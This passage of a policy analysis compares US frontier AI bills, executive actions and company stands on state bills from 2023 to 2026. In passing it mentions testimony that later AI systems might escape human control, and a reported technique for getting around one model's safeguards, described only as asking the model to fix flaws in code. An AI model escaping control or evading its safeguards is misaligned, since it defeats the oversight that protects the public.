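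In the virus case, the assessor would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. A final order could be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding. Bullock's list of the main provisions on catastrophic risk in the June draft does not include this power. OpenAI had opposed giving CAISI such a power, although here the Secretary would hold it and could use it only in emergencies.

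The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the one OpenAI wanted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the clause as covering only the "governance functions the Act occupies". OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws that address the same *risks* as the federal law. A 2028 state law letting officials halt a dangerous model would be overridden under OpenAI's wording, but it might survive under the FRONTIER Act, because halting a release is not transparency, auditing or incident reporting. A developer would surely argue in court that the state law conflicted with the federal system for emergency orders, and might win, but the clause itself wouldn't decide the case.

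The summary is less clear about existing state laws. Its ban on "new substantive obligations" could leave them in place, but the office also says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes. States would keep a role in enforcement, since a state attorney general who opted in could sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million a day.

For the families in the hospital case, the FRONTIER Act is better than the blueprint, which doesn't address the issue. The Act preserves generally applicable state laws, which should include ordinary negligence, so the families could probably still sue the developer. Suing the developer's assessor would be much harder, because the bill would make licensed verification organizations immune under federal and state law from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused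 by willful misconduct, which the families would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity could make it easier to recruit assessors, who might otherwise face ruinous claims, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

### Where the companies and the bills stand

OpenAI gave the June draft qualified support. In July Lehane called it "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were "worthy of support", while noting that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect. The FRONTIER Act, with its emergency orders and narrower preemption, appeared eight days later, so we can't infer from his praise whether OpenAI would accept either.

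Anthropic's framework would limit preemption to functions that Congress had actually taken over, which closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's approach. That makes the bill easier for Anthropic to support than the June draft, but it doesn't mean Anthropic has endorsed it. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would meet only part of Google's 2025 request that Congress override state laws on frontier models generally. Google, Microsoft and Meta don't appear to have taken detailed public positions on either House bill. Obernolte's announcement of the FRONTIER Act quotes six members of Congress and no companies.

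Trade groups have been more forthcoming, though their statements can hide differences among their members. TechNet, which represents technology executives, said the June draft should advance the conversation about clear national rules and avoiding "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". It did not endorse the audits or any other specific duty. Other industry groups opposed the draft, as did labor and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. The duties that made preemption acceptable to Trahan were therefore a possible obstacle to the president's signature.

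None of these bills had become law by the fall. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

The Senate talks seemed more promising for a while. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described that bill as the one most likely to lead to action in 2026, but the negotiators disagreed about how far it should go, and in particular about who would run the safety tests. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when the new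 Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

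## Does national security language bring different rules with it?

While Congress was arguing over its AI bills in the summer of 2026, the Trump administration acted on frontier models by itself twice, citing national security each time. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing. On June 12, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models so tightly that the company switched them off for every customer.

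Companies had been using similar language in their own requests for years. If that language changes which rules they ask for, or which ones officials grant, then removing it before comparing two proposals would leave out part of what matters.

### What companies wanted besides rules on models

In March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the White House's request for ideas. The table compares their main requests, other than those on testing and state law, with what they had asked for earlier.

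| Request | March 2025 | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | OpenAI wanted to keep the tiered system for chip exports but admit more countries to the top tier. Anthropic wanted tighter limits. Google objected to the burden on American cloud companies. | Google proposed new trade controls on some AI software in May 2023. Anthropic asked Congress to secure the chip supply chain that July. Altman called for clearer export rules in 2024. |
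| Copyright | OpenAI and Google wanted training on copyrighted works to stay legal. Anthropic didn't raise it. | All three defended such training to the US Copyright Office in October 2023. |
| Energy and data centers | All three wanted faster permits and more power. Anthropic set a target of 50 gigawatts by 2027. | Google had asked for more transmission lines in 2022, to support clean energy. OpenAI made detailed requests in 2024. Apparently new for Anthropic. |
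| Government purchasing | All three wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. | Apparently new for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google already sold cloud services to agencies. |

Most of these requests therefore predate the 2025 submissions. Their appearance together doesn't show much either, because the government had listed export controls, intellectual property, energy and procurement among the topics in its notice.

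Copyright is the clearest example of companies giving a new reason for an old request. In 2023 they mainly argued that existing law already allowed them to train models on copyrighted works. In 2025 OpenAI warned that America would effectively lose the AI race if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not. Its main request, to keep training legal as fair use, had barely changed. But OpenAI also wanted the government to discourage other countries from applying stricter copyright rules to American companies, which is much easier to justify by international competition than by an interpretation of American copyright law.

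All three companies wanted America to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about export controls. Anthropic, which sells no chips, wanted the government to restrict more of them, including Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Google, which rents computing power to customers around the world, complained that the existing rule would hurt American cloud providers. A reader could have predicted each company's request better from its commercial position than from its language.

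OpenAI's energy requests grew quickly. In an October letter to the White House's science office, Lehane (2025) called for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51, and called the difference an "electron gap". He also wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, create a national reserve of copper and other materials, and shorten reviews under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.

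Most of the letter's requests could be made without national security language. A company could ask for the same power lines to lower household electricity bills, and Lehane made that argument too. The size of the target is harder to separate from that language. One hundred gigawatts is about twice what the United States added in 2024, and the comparison with China makes it look modest.

The letter also shows that race language can support deregulation outside AI law. Faster environmental reviews would change how much say a data center's neighbors have over its generators, but not what a developer must do before releasing a dangerous model.

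### Which harms dropped out

At the May 2023 Senate hearing, Altman called AI models' ability to persuade people and spread disinformation one of his greatest concerns. With an election coming the next year, he thought some regulation would be wise. He also expected AI to affect jobs, and said the government would have to do most of the work to limit the damage. His written testimony also covered privacy, children's safety and factual accuracy.

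Two months later, Amodei told the same subcommittee about the dangers in order of how soon he expected them. He said that bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present, that AI might help people carry out biological attacks within two or three years, and that later systems might escape human control.

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing federal laws that focused on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. Neither company's list of severe or catastrophic risks included election disinformation, job losses, bias or privacy.

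Suppose testers find that a new model is extremely good at persuading people not to vote. Under the manipulation threshold that Altman suggested to Senator Ossoff in 2023, the developer would need a license to release it. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint doesn't name persuasion among the severe risks, so under that plan the developer could release the model without the government examining that ability.

That difference affects what the law would cover, so it counts as a change in the rules requested. Jobs are a different case, because Altman had expressed concern about employment in 2023 but had not proposed a rule that a later OpenAI document could drop. In his October 2025 letter, Lehane discussed jobs mainly in terms of the additional workers the AI industry would need. He estimated that OpenAI's building plans would require about a fifth of the country's existing workforce in skilled trades such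 as specialized electricians and mechanics.

National security language fits the shorter list of harms, since armies and intelligence agencies worry more about hacking than about biased hiring software. But safety language can narrow a law in the same way. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so the risk of a model putting a million people out of work would not count. The companies may also have revised their views of the dangers. AI seems to have disrupted the 2024 elections less than many people expected, while models became far better at hacking.

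Some of the harms that seem to be missing from the companies' proposals are still in them. OpenAI, for example, left the protection of young people to the states. A child-safety advocate could reasonably worry about that choice, but it doesn't mean OpenAI wanted no law on the subject.

### Does race language protect companies from rules?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief assumes that the leading country can keep its lead, that regulation significantly slows its companies, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

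Abiri rejects three arguments for deregulating AI. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gave up oversight would gain only a brief advantage. He argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. He also thinks deregulated AI would give adversaries better tools for cyberattacks now and for biological weapons later. He thinks the belief in deregulation survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

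The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that companies once invoked the race with China mainly to resist regulation, and that the same rhetoric is now also used to justify public help for the industry. OpenAI's October 2025 letter fits that description, since the company requested tax credits, loans and faster permits.

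The history of the June 2 executive order also supports the critics. Trump was due to sign a version of it on May 21 but refused, saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

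According to BGR, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump settled on 30. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) described the May draft as nearly identical to the final order, but cutting the maximum testing time by two-thirds could matter a great deal to evaluators looking for a dangerous ability.

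Even so, Trump signed the order, and he used the language of the AI race to justify it. In the opening section, he criticizes "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to enhance America's "global AI dominance". The order then creates a testing program. Anthropic welcomed the order as a step in "strengthening America's leadership in AI", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. Within two weeks, the same administration had used America's lead as a reason both to reject government testing and to introduce it.

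Chip export controls, another common answer to Abiri's charge that race language shields AI developers, are weaker evidence than they look. Officials have used rivalry with China to justify these strict, compulsory rules, but the rules mostly bind companies that make or sell chips, and they handicap the foreign competitors of the AI companies that support them. Answering the charge requires a case in which race language led to a restriction on an AI developer.

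President Biden's October 2023 executive order is a better example. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that it imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biden presented it mainly as an order on safe and trustworthy AI, but he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era national security law, to make companies report the results of their safety tests.

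Abiri's point about how quickly AI spreads can also be used to argue against regulation. If a foreign developer can match an American model within months, a rule that binds only the American one prevents less harm. That is an argument for international agreements or for protecting models from theft, but a company could also use it against a domestic license. The evidence supports a weaker version of Abiri's claim, which is that race language gives officials a ready reason to weaken a rule but doesn't reliably lead them to do so.

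### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in November 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. He complained in his announcement that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

The body's powers hardly changed when "safety" was dropped from its name. Under both names it tested models through voluntary agreements with developers, and it could not stop a release. It had also worked on national security before the change. In 2024, for example, it set up a task force with defense and intelligence agencies to study the risks AI models posed in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

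Some of the institute's duties did change. Lutnick wanted it to look for security flaws and foreign influence in Chinese and other foreign models, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Those tasks concern competition between countries much more than the safety of American products. The institute's parent body also removed references to AI safety and fairness from its instructions to outside research partners, but it did so months before Lutnick announced the new name.

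On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI therefore took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

More important changes had already begun under the old name. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that Congress started asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. The center had no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026),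 citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there.

These changes affect what OpenAI's blueprint would do, although OpenAI hasn't rewritten it. In June the company was in effect asking for tests by technical staff at the Commerce Department. That month a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the center's evaluators answer to the president's advisers instead, the same request would give the White House more influence over what the government tells developers about their models.

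Trump's change of vocabulary could eventually affect the rules as well. He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). If the definition covers everything people now call AI, agencies will mostly just have to change their wording. If it covers only the most capable systems, and agencies use it to decide which products their programs apply to, the new term will change the rules too.

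### The order and the directive

The administration's two actions in June 2026 are unusually useful to compare because they came ten days apart and both concerned the hacking abilities of frontier models.

| | Executive order, June 2 | Commerce directive, June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates for their cyber capabilities | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
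| What the developer must do | Nothing, though it may give the government early access | Obtain a license before giving any foreign national access |
| When it applies | Up to 30 days before the developer gives other trusted partners access | After release |
| Who judges | The NSA director, consulting other officials | The Commerce Department |
| Power to stop a release | None | Refusal of a license |
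| Penalty | None | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This doesn't rule out measures like the directive, because the limit applies only to the powers that section creates. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

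Commerce's directive was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license for a particular transaction. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving access to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide, which gave the export rule the practical effect of a recall.

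The Commerce Department cited a law on emerging technologies that are essential to national security and a regulation meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's lawyers considered both uses new. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the directive.

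The episode began when an American company complained to senior officials about a way to get around Fable's safeguards, according to public reports cited by Mayer Brown. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

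Anthropic objected to a license requirement, but it did not oppose licensing in general. It repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the government's concern.

The directive was also unexpected from this administration. In May 2025 Commerce had announced that it would rescind Biden's rule on the export of advanced chips and AI models, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the directive "a remarkable contrast" with that approach. It also noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk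 in February. If so, the directive would be better evidence of a quarrel between the government and one company than of how officials generally respond to national security arguments.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The department ended the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). These were the most severe federal restrictions on an American AI model, and they lasted 18 days without a vote in Congress.

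Those 18 days may have made it harder for companies to refuse requests under the voluntary program. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its own new model a limited release on the day of the partial exemption. Mayer Brown described a developer that did the same that day at the government's request. The developer called the arrangement a "short-term step" toward a repeatable process for future models. No rule required it to agree, but any company asked to delay a release that week had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two models.

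The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Most of the ten fields can't be filled in without the text. Even the text might not show whether the program invites companies to cooperate or informally punishes them for refusing.

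### How far the frame predicts the request

National security language is a fairly good guide to which dangers a measure will cover and which officials will run it. The June 2026 executive order directed the NSA to judge models by a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The virus model from the earlier example might not have qualified for that program if it was poor at hacking. In October the administration put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of another task force on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Officials who handle classified threats can learn things that CAISI can't, but they are less likely to publish what they find or to look for bias in hiring software.

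National security language does not reliably predict how strict the rules will be. Google and Anthropic both used it in March 2025 to support different testing rules, and the administration's own measures varied even more. In September, three months after the directive, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to the Associated Press.

A company that persuades officials to treat AI as a matter of national security also makes it easier for them to use export and defense laws that Congress passed for other purposes. A comparison of the rules companies ask for will miss this effect, even if it keeps the phrase "national security" wherever it defines a provision. Anthropic had asked for limits on Chinese access to chips and for a blocking power with clear standards. The government instead used export law to restrict Anthropic's own models,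 without such standards.

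## Do companies' stands on state bills match their published proposals?

A state bill puts a company in a milder version of Anthropic's position with the export directive, whose terms Anthropic did not choose. Someone else writes the bill, and the company has to support it, oppose it, ask for changes or keep quiet. Because the bill may pass, the company's response is better evidence of what it wants than a general statement is.

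Opposition to a bill can be ambiguous, though, because bills bundle provisions. In July 2024, California's SB 1047 covered both catastrophic risk and how cloud companies priced computing power, so a company could have opposed it without objecting to any safety test. Support can be ambiguous too. After OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, Lehane called the company's blanket support an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. His explanation is surprising because the shield was the bill's central provision.

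Trade groups also speak for companies, sometimes without their agreement. NetChoice opposed an Illinois bill in its testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), but noted in a footnote that its views "do not necessarily represent the views of NetChoice members".

The Future of Life Institute publishes a useful indicator of companies' positions on AI legislation. But the institute advocates for stricter rules, its indicator leaves out Microsoft, and some entries are doubtful when compared with the companies' letters.

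### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* reports that developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down. Developers would also have needed a written safety plan. In the July 2024 version, their tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance, and the state could have sued developers for large penalties before any harm occurred.

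On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it didn't support this version of the bill but would if legislators adopted all of its amendments. It wanted the state to require a published safety plan without dictating the plan's contents. Hank Dempsey, who signed the letter, argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. He argued that a state agency with no experience building these models might require the wrong things.

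Dempsey wanted to rely on liability instead. A developer would share responsibility for a catastrophe if weaknesses in its plan had contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model. He wrote that a developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack.

Legislators made some of the changes. In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Amodei described the amended bill as about halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic wanted (Anthropic, 2024).

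| Anthropic's request in July | Amended bill, as Amodei described it in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency gained some of its powers |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Enforcement much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders on the whole bill |
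| Consider the quality of a developer's plan when deciding whether it took reasonable care | Included |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No change |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | Deadline still too short for Anthropic |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Still too broad for Anthropic |

Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He still worried about compulsory audits, because a state agency would set binding requirements for auditors and the bill's language left room for overreach.

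The compulsory safety tests that Amodei had recommended to senators a year earlier would have kept the virus model off the market. Under Anthropic's July 2024 version, the developer could have released the model after publishing an honest plan and following it, unless the state could show that the catastrophic risk was imminent. Anthropic was now asking for a weaker rule than Amodei had recommended, though Dempsey still cited his testimony as evidence of the danger.

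Amodei expected his view of regulation to change. He thought more prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two or three years, once best practices were better established. Anthropic's support for stricter bills in 2026 is therefore less surprising.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) began its argument by recalling its support for federal regulation that would keep America ahead in AI. Kwon argued that federal policy would do more for innovation than a patchwork of state laws, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*, and that companies might leave California. He also thought harms that bear on national security, such as those from biological and nuclear weapons, were "best managed by the federal government and agencies"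 (quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*).

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The Future of Life Institute's indicator lists third-party evaluations and incident reporting among OpenAI's objections. If Wiener was right, the indicator overstates how specific OpenAI's objections were.

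Kwon's argument is consistent with Altman's 2023 proposal to the Senate for a federal agency, but it fits poorly with the rest of his testimony. SB 1047 was much milder than Altman's scheme because it would have let developers write their own safety plans and release models without a license. If OpenAI objected only to state regulation, it could have asked Congress to impose the same duties. Instead, it asked for voluntary federal testing in March 2025 and didn't propose mandatory federal duties in any detail until June 2026.

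Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, according to the Future of Life Institute, which cites letters about the bill. Google warned that requirements such as testing before release would burden developers and that state oversight could fragment regulation. This fits its 2023 preference for existing regulators. Meta considered the requirements too broad. The institute also lists "licensing" among Meta's objections, although the bill didn't require a license.

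Microsoft would have been a particularly good test because it had proposed licensing in a policy paper the year before, but there is too little record of what it did about SB 1047 to compare with that paper. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

### SB 53, the California law that passed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes its requirements in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and the results of their risk assessments, report serious incidents to the government, protect whistleblowers, and keep their own published commitments. So releasing the virus model would be illegal if the developer's published framework ruled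 it out, but a vaguer framework might allow it.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained that legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which closely resembled the transparency law it had proposed that July, but said it would still prefer a federal standard. Amodei had expressed the same preference in his August 2024 letter, writing that these issues might be best handled federally "in theory" but that he doubted Congress would act in time. The Future of Life Institute nonetheless describes the preference as a departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state action.

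The indicator lists no public stance on SB 53 for OpenAI. That is narrowly correct, but in August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom to recommend policies that would avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" with other democracies' rules. It had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and it said the code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. In a public summary of the letter, OpenAI asked readers to imagine running the Space Race with California's technology companies tangled in state-by-state regulation.

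The letter fits OpenAI's March 2025 request for relief from state frontier laws. But the argument about duplication is weaker than it looks, because if OpenAI was already going to do most of this for Europe, doing it for California too would have taken little extra work.

Google's position is known mainly through TechNet, a trade group that represents it. TechNet opposed SB 53 because it thought the bill was too broad and its disclosures could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. The indicator lists no public stance for Meta.

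### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began with an audit requirement. Legislators removed it after "months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The amended law resembles California's in requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, produce a report for each new model and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the New York law has no whistleblower provisions. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

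Most of the industry's public opposition came from trade groups. Tech:NYC, which the Future of Life Institute says Meta co-founded, warned that the bill could restrict innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which has Meta as a member and ties to Google, asked Governor Kathy Hochul for a veto. The AI Alliance, also affiliated with Meta, wrote to state leaders opposing the bill. Opposing the bill would be consistent with Meta's and Google's 2025 calls for federal law to override state AI laws, but these letters don't show what either company thought of a particular clause or whether it helped to remove the audits.

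The indicator has no entry on RAISE for OpenAI or Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI's Lehane praised New York for showing that other states could adopt California's approach. By then the bill no longer required audits, so we can't infer from his praise whether OpenAI would have accepted the original version.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and reports. The law gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

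An auditor can catch a developer that breaks its own rules, but not one that follows weak rules. A developer that wanted to release the virus model could first weaken its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor could then truthfully report that the developer had complied.

Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI said the bill would help create a national standard for the most capable models. Fourteen months earlier, it had asked the federal government for relief from state laws on frontier AI. OpenAI testified in May 2026 and published its blueprint in June, so its new position was visible in its stand on the bill before it appeared in a policy paper.

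Anthropic helped shape the amendments, along with the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the advocacy group Secure AI. The amendments delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, specified who could serve as an auditor, and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert doesn't attribute particular changes to Anthropic. In April the company had supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. Fortune reported that this bill would have made developers liable for serious harm to children, so Anthropic may have settled for less than it wanted.

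Illinois requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic had wanted California to extend the same deadline to 15 days. Dempsey had argued that such a short deadline would distract people dealing with the incident. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or accepted a clause it disliked in order to get the others.

The trade groups concentrated on the audits. NetChoice argued that developers would have to "hire non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". It wanted legislators to remove the requirement or commission a study first. NetChoice is right that no generally accepted auditing standards exist for frontier safety. But checking whether a company did what it promised is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, and the delay gives auditors time to prepare. WIRED reported that Secure AI's policy director, Scott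 Wisor, expected large accounting firms to be able to do the work.

CCIA and TechNet also objected to the audits, as did Chamber of Progress, which lists Google as a partner. Google and Meta did not immediately answer NBC News' questions about the bill, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A month later, Google proposed its FARO, which would also require yearly compliance audits. If Chamber of Progress was speaking for Google, then Google opposed a state audit and later asked for a very similar one under federal supervision. Google could defend both positions by arguing for a single national auditor, but it doesn't appear to have explained its view of the Illinois bill.

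### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate went further than Illinois by adding outside evaluations of the models themselves to an economic development bill. The bill, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large developers to publish a risk report every 180 days and undergo a yearly compliance audit. Independent evaluators would also assess each type of catastrophic risk from a developer's models at least once every 120 days. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and would state publicly whether they disagreed with the developer's conclusions.

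Under this proposal, the evaluators could report that the virus model was dangerous even if the developer had fully followed its framework. But if the developer released the model just after an evaluation, the next could be almost four months away, and the evaluators would have another 30 days to publish their report. Ryan (2026) noted in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

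Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Its support is consistent with the framework it had published in June, which would also require outside evaluation, but not with the July 2024 letter, in which Anthropic wanted developers to decide what their safety plans contained and most judgments about the plans' quality to wait until after a disaster.

OpenAI opposed the proposal. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking apart and rebuilding the engine. OpenAI warned that the evaluations would slow the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks. In August it wrote to legislators suggesting yearly audits like those in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety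 Bill*. PYMNTS, summarizing a report in The Information, also named Google as an opponent but gave no separate reason.

The evaluation clause schedules evaluations by the calendar and doesn't require any release to wait for one, so a developer could release a cybersecurity model at any point between evaluations. A release could still be delayed if the same employees had to prepare it and answer the evaluators' questions, or if the company held the model back to avoid a bad report.

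OpenAI's objection to state control is more consistent with its published proposals, because Lehane had already warned states against highly technical reviews. Massachusetts would leave those reviews to private evaluators, who might also lack classified information.

OpenAI was rejecting something close to the outside technical assessments that it had proposed in its June blueprint. The Massachusetts evaluators would likewise examine how far models could automate AI research, and would have access to the developer's unreleased models. The proposals differ mainly in who would certify the evaluators and how often they would report.

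The proposal was still pending in early December. Mendelsohn (2026) reported in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators from the two chambers had been working on the bill since July 30. The House version contains no frontier AI provisions, and the whole bill will expire if the chambers don't agree by January 5, 2027.

### The record by company

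The table compares each company's stand on SB 1047 with its 2023 proposals, and its stands on later bills with its nearest detailed proposals. "Too thin" means the stand or the proposal is too unclear to compare.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed. Fits on federal control, conflicts on strictness | Sought amendments, then leaned in favor. Conflicts | Opposed. Fits | Opposed. Too thin | Too thin |
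| SB 53 | Asked California to avoid duplicating other rules. Fits | Supported. Fits | Trade group opposed. Too thin | Too thin | Too thin |
| RAISE | Too thin | Too thin | Trade groups opposed. Too thin | Too thin |
| SB 315 | Supported. Conflicts with March 2025, fits June 2026 | Supported. Stricter than its 2025 proposal, fits June 2026 | Trade group opposed. Too thin | Too thin | Too thin |
| Massachusetts | Opposed. Fits on federal control, conflicts on outside evaluation | Supported. Fits | Opposed. Probably fits | Too thin | Too thin |

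Fifteen of the 25 entries contain too little information to use, and eight of the other ten concern OpenAI or Anthropic. Any general claim about how "AI companies" treat state bills therefore rests mostly on these two.

### Disclosure duties and outside checks

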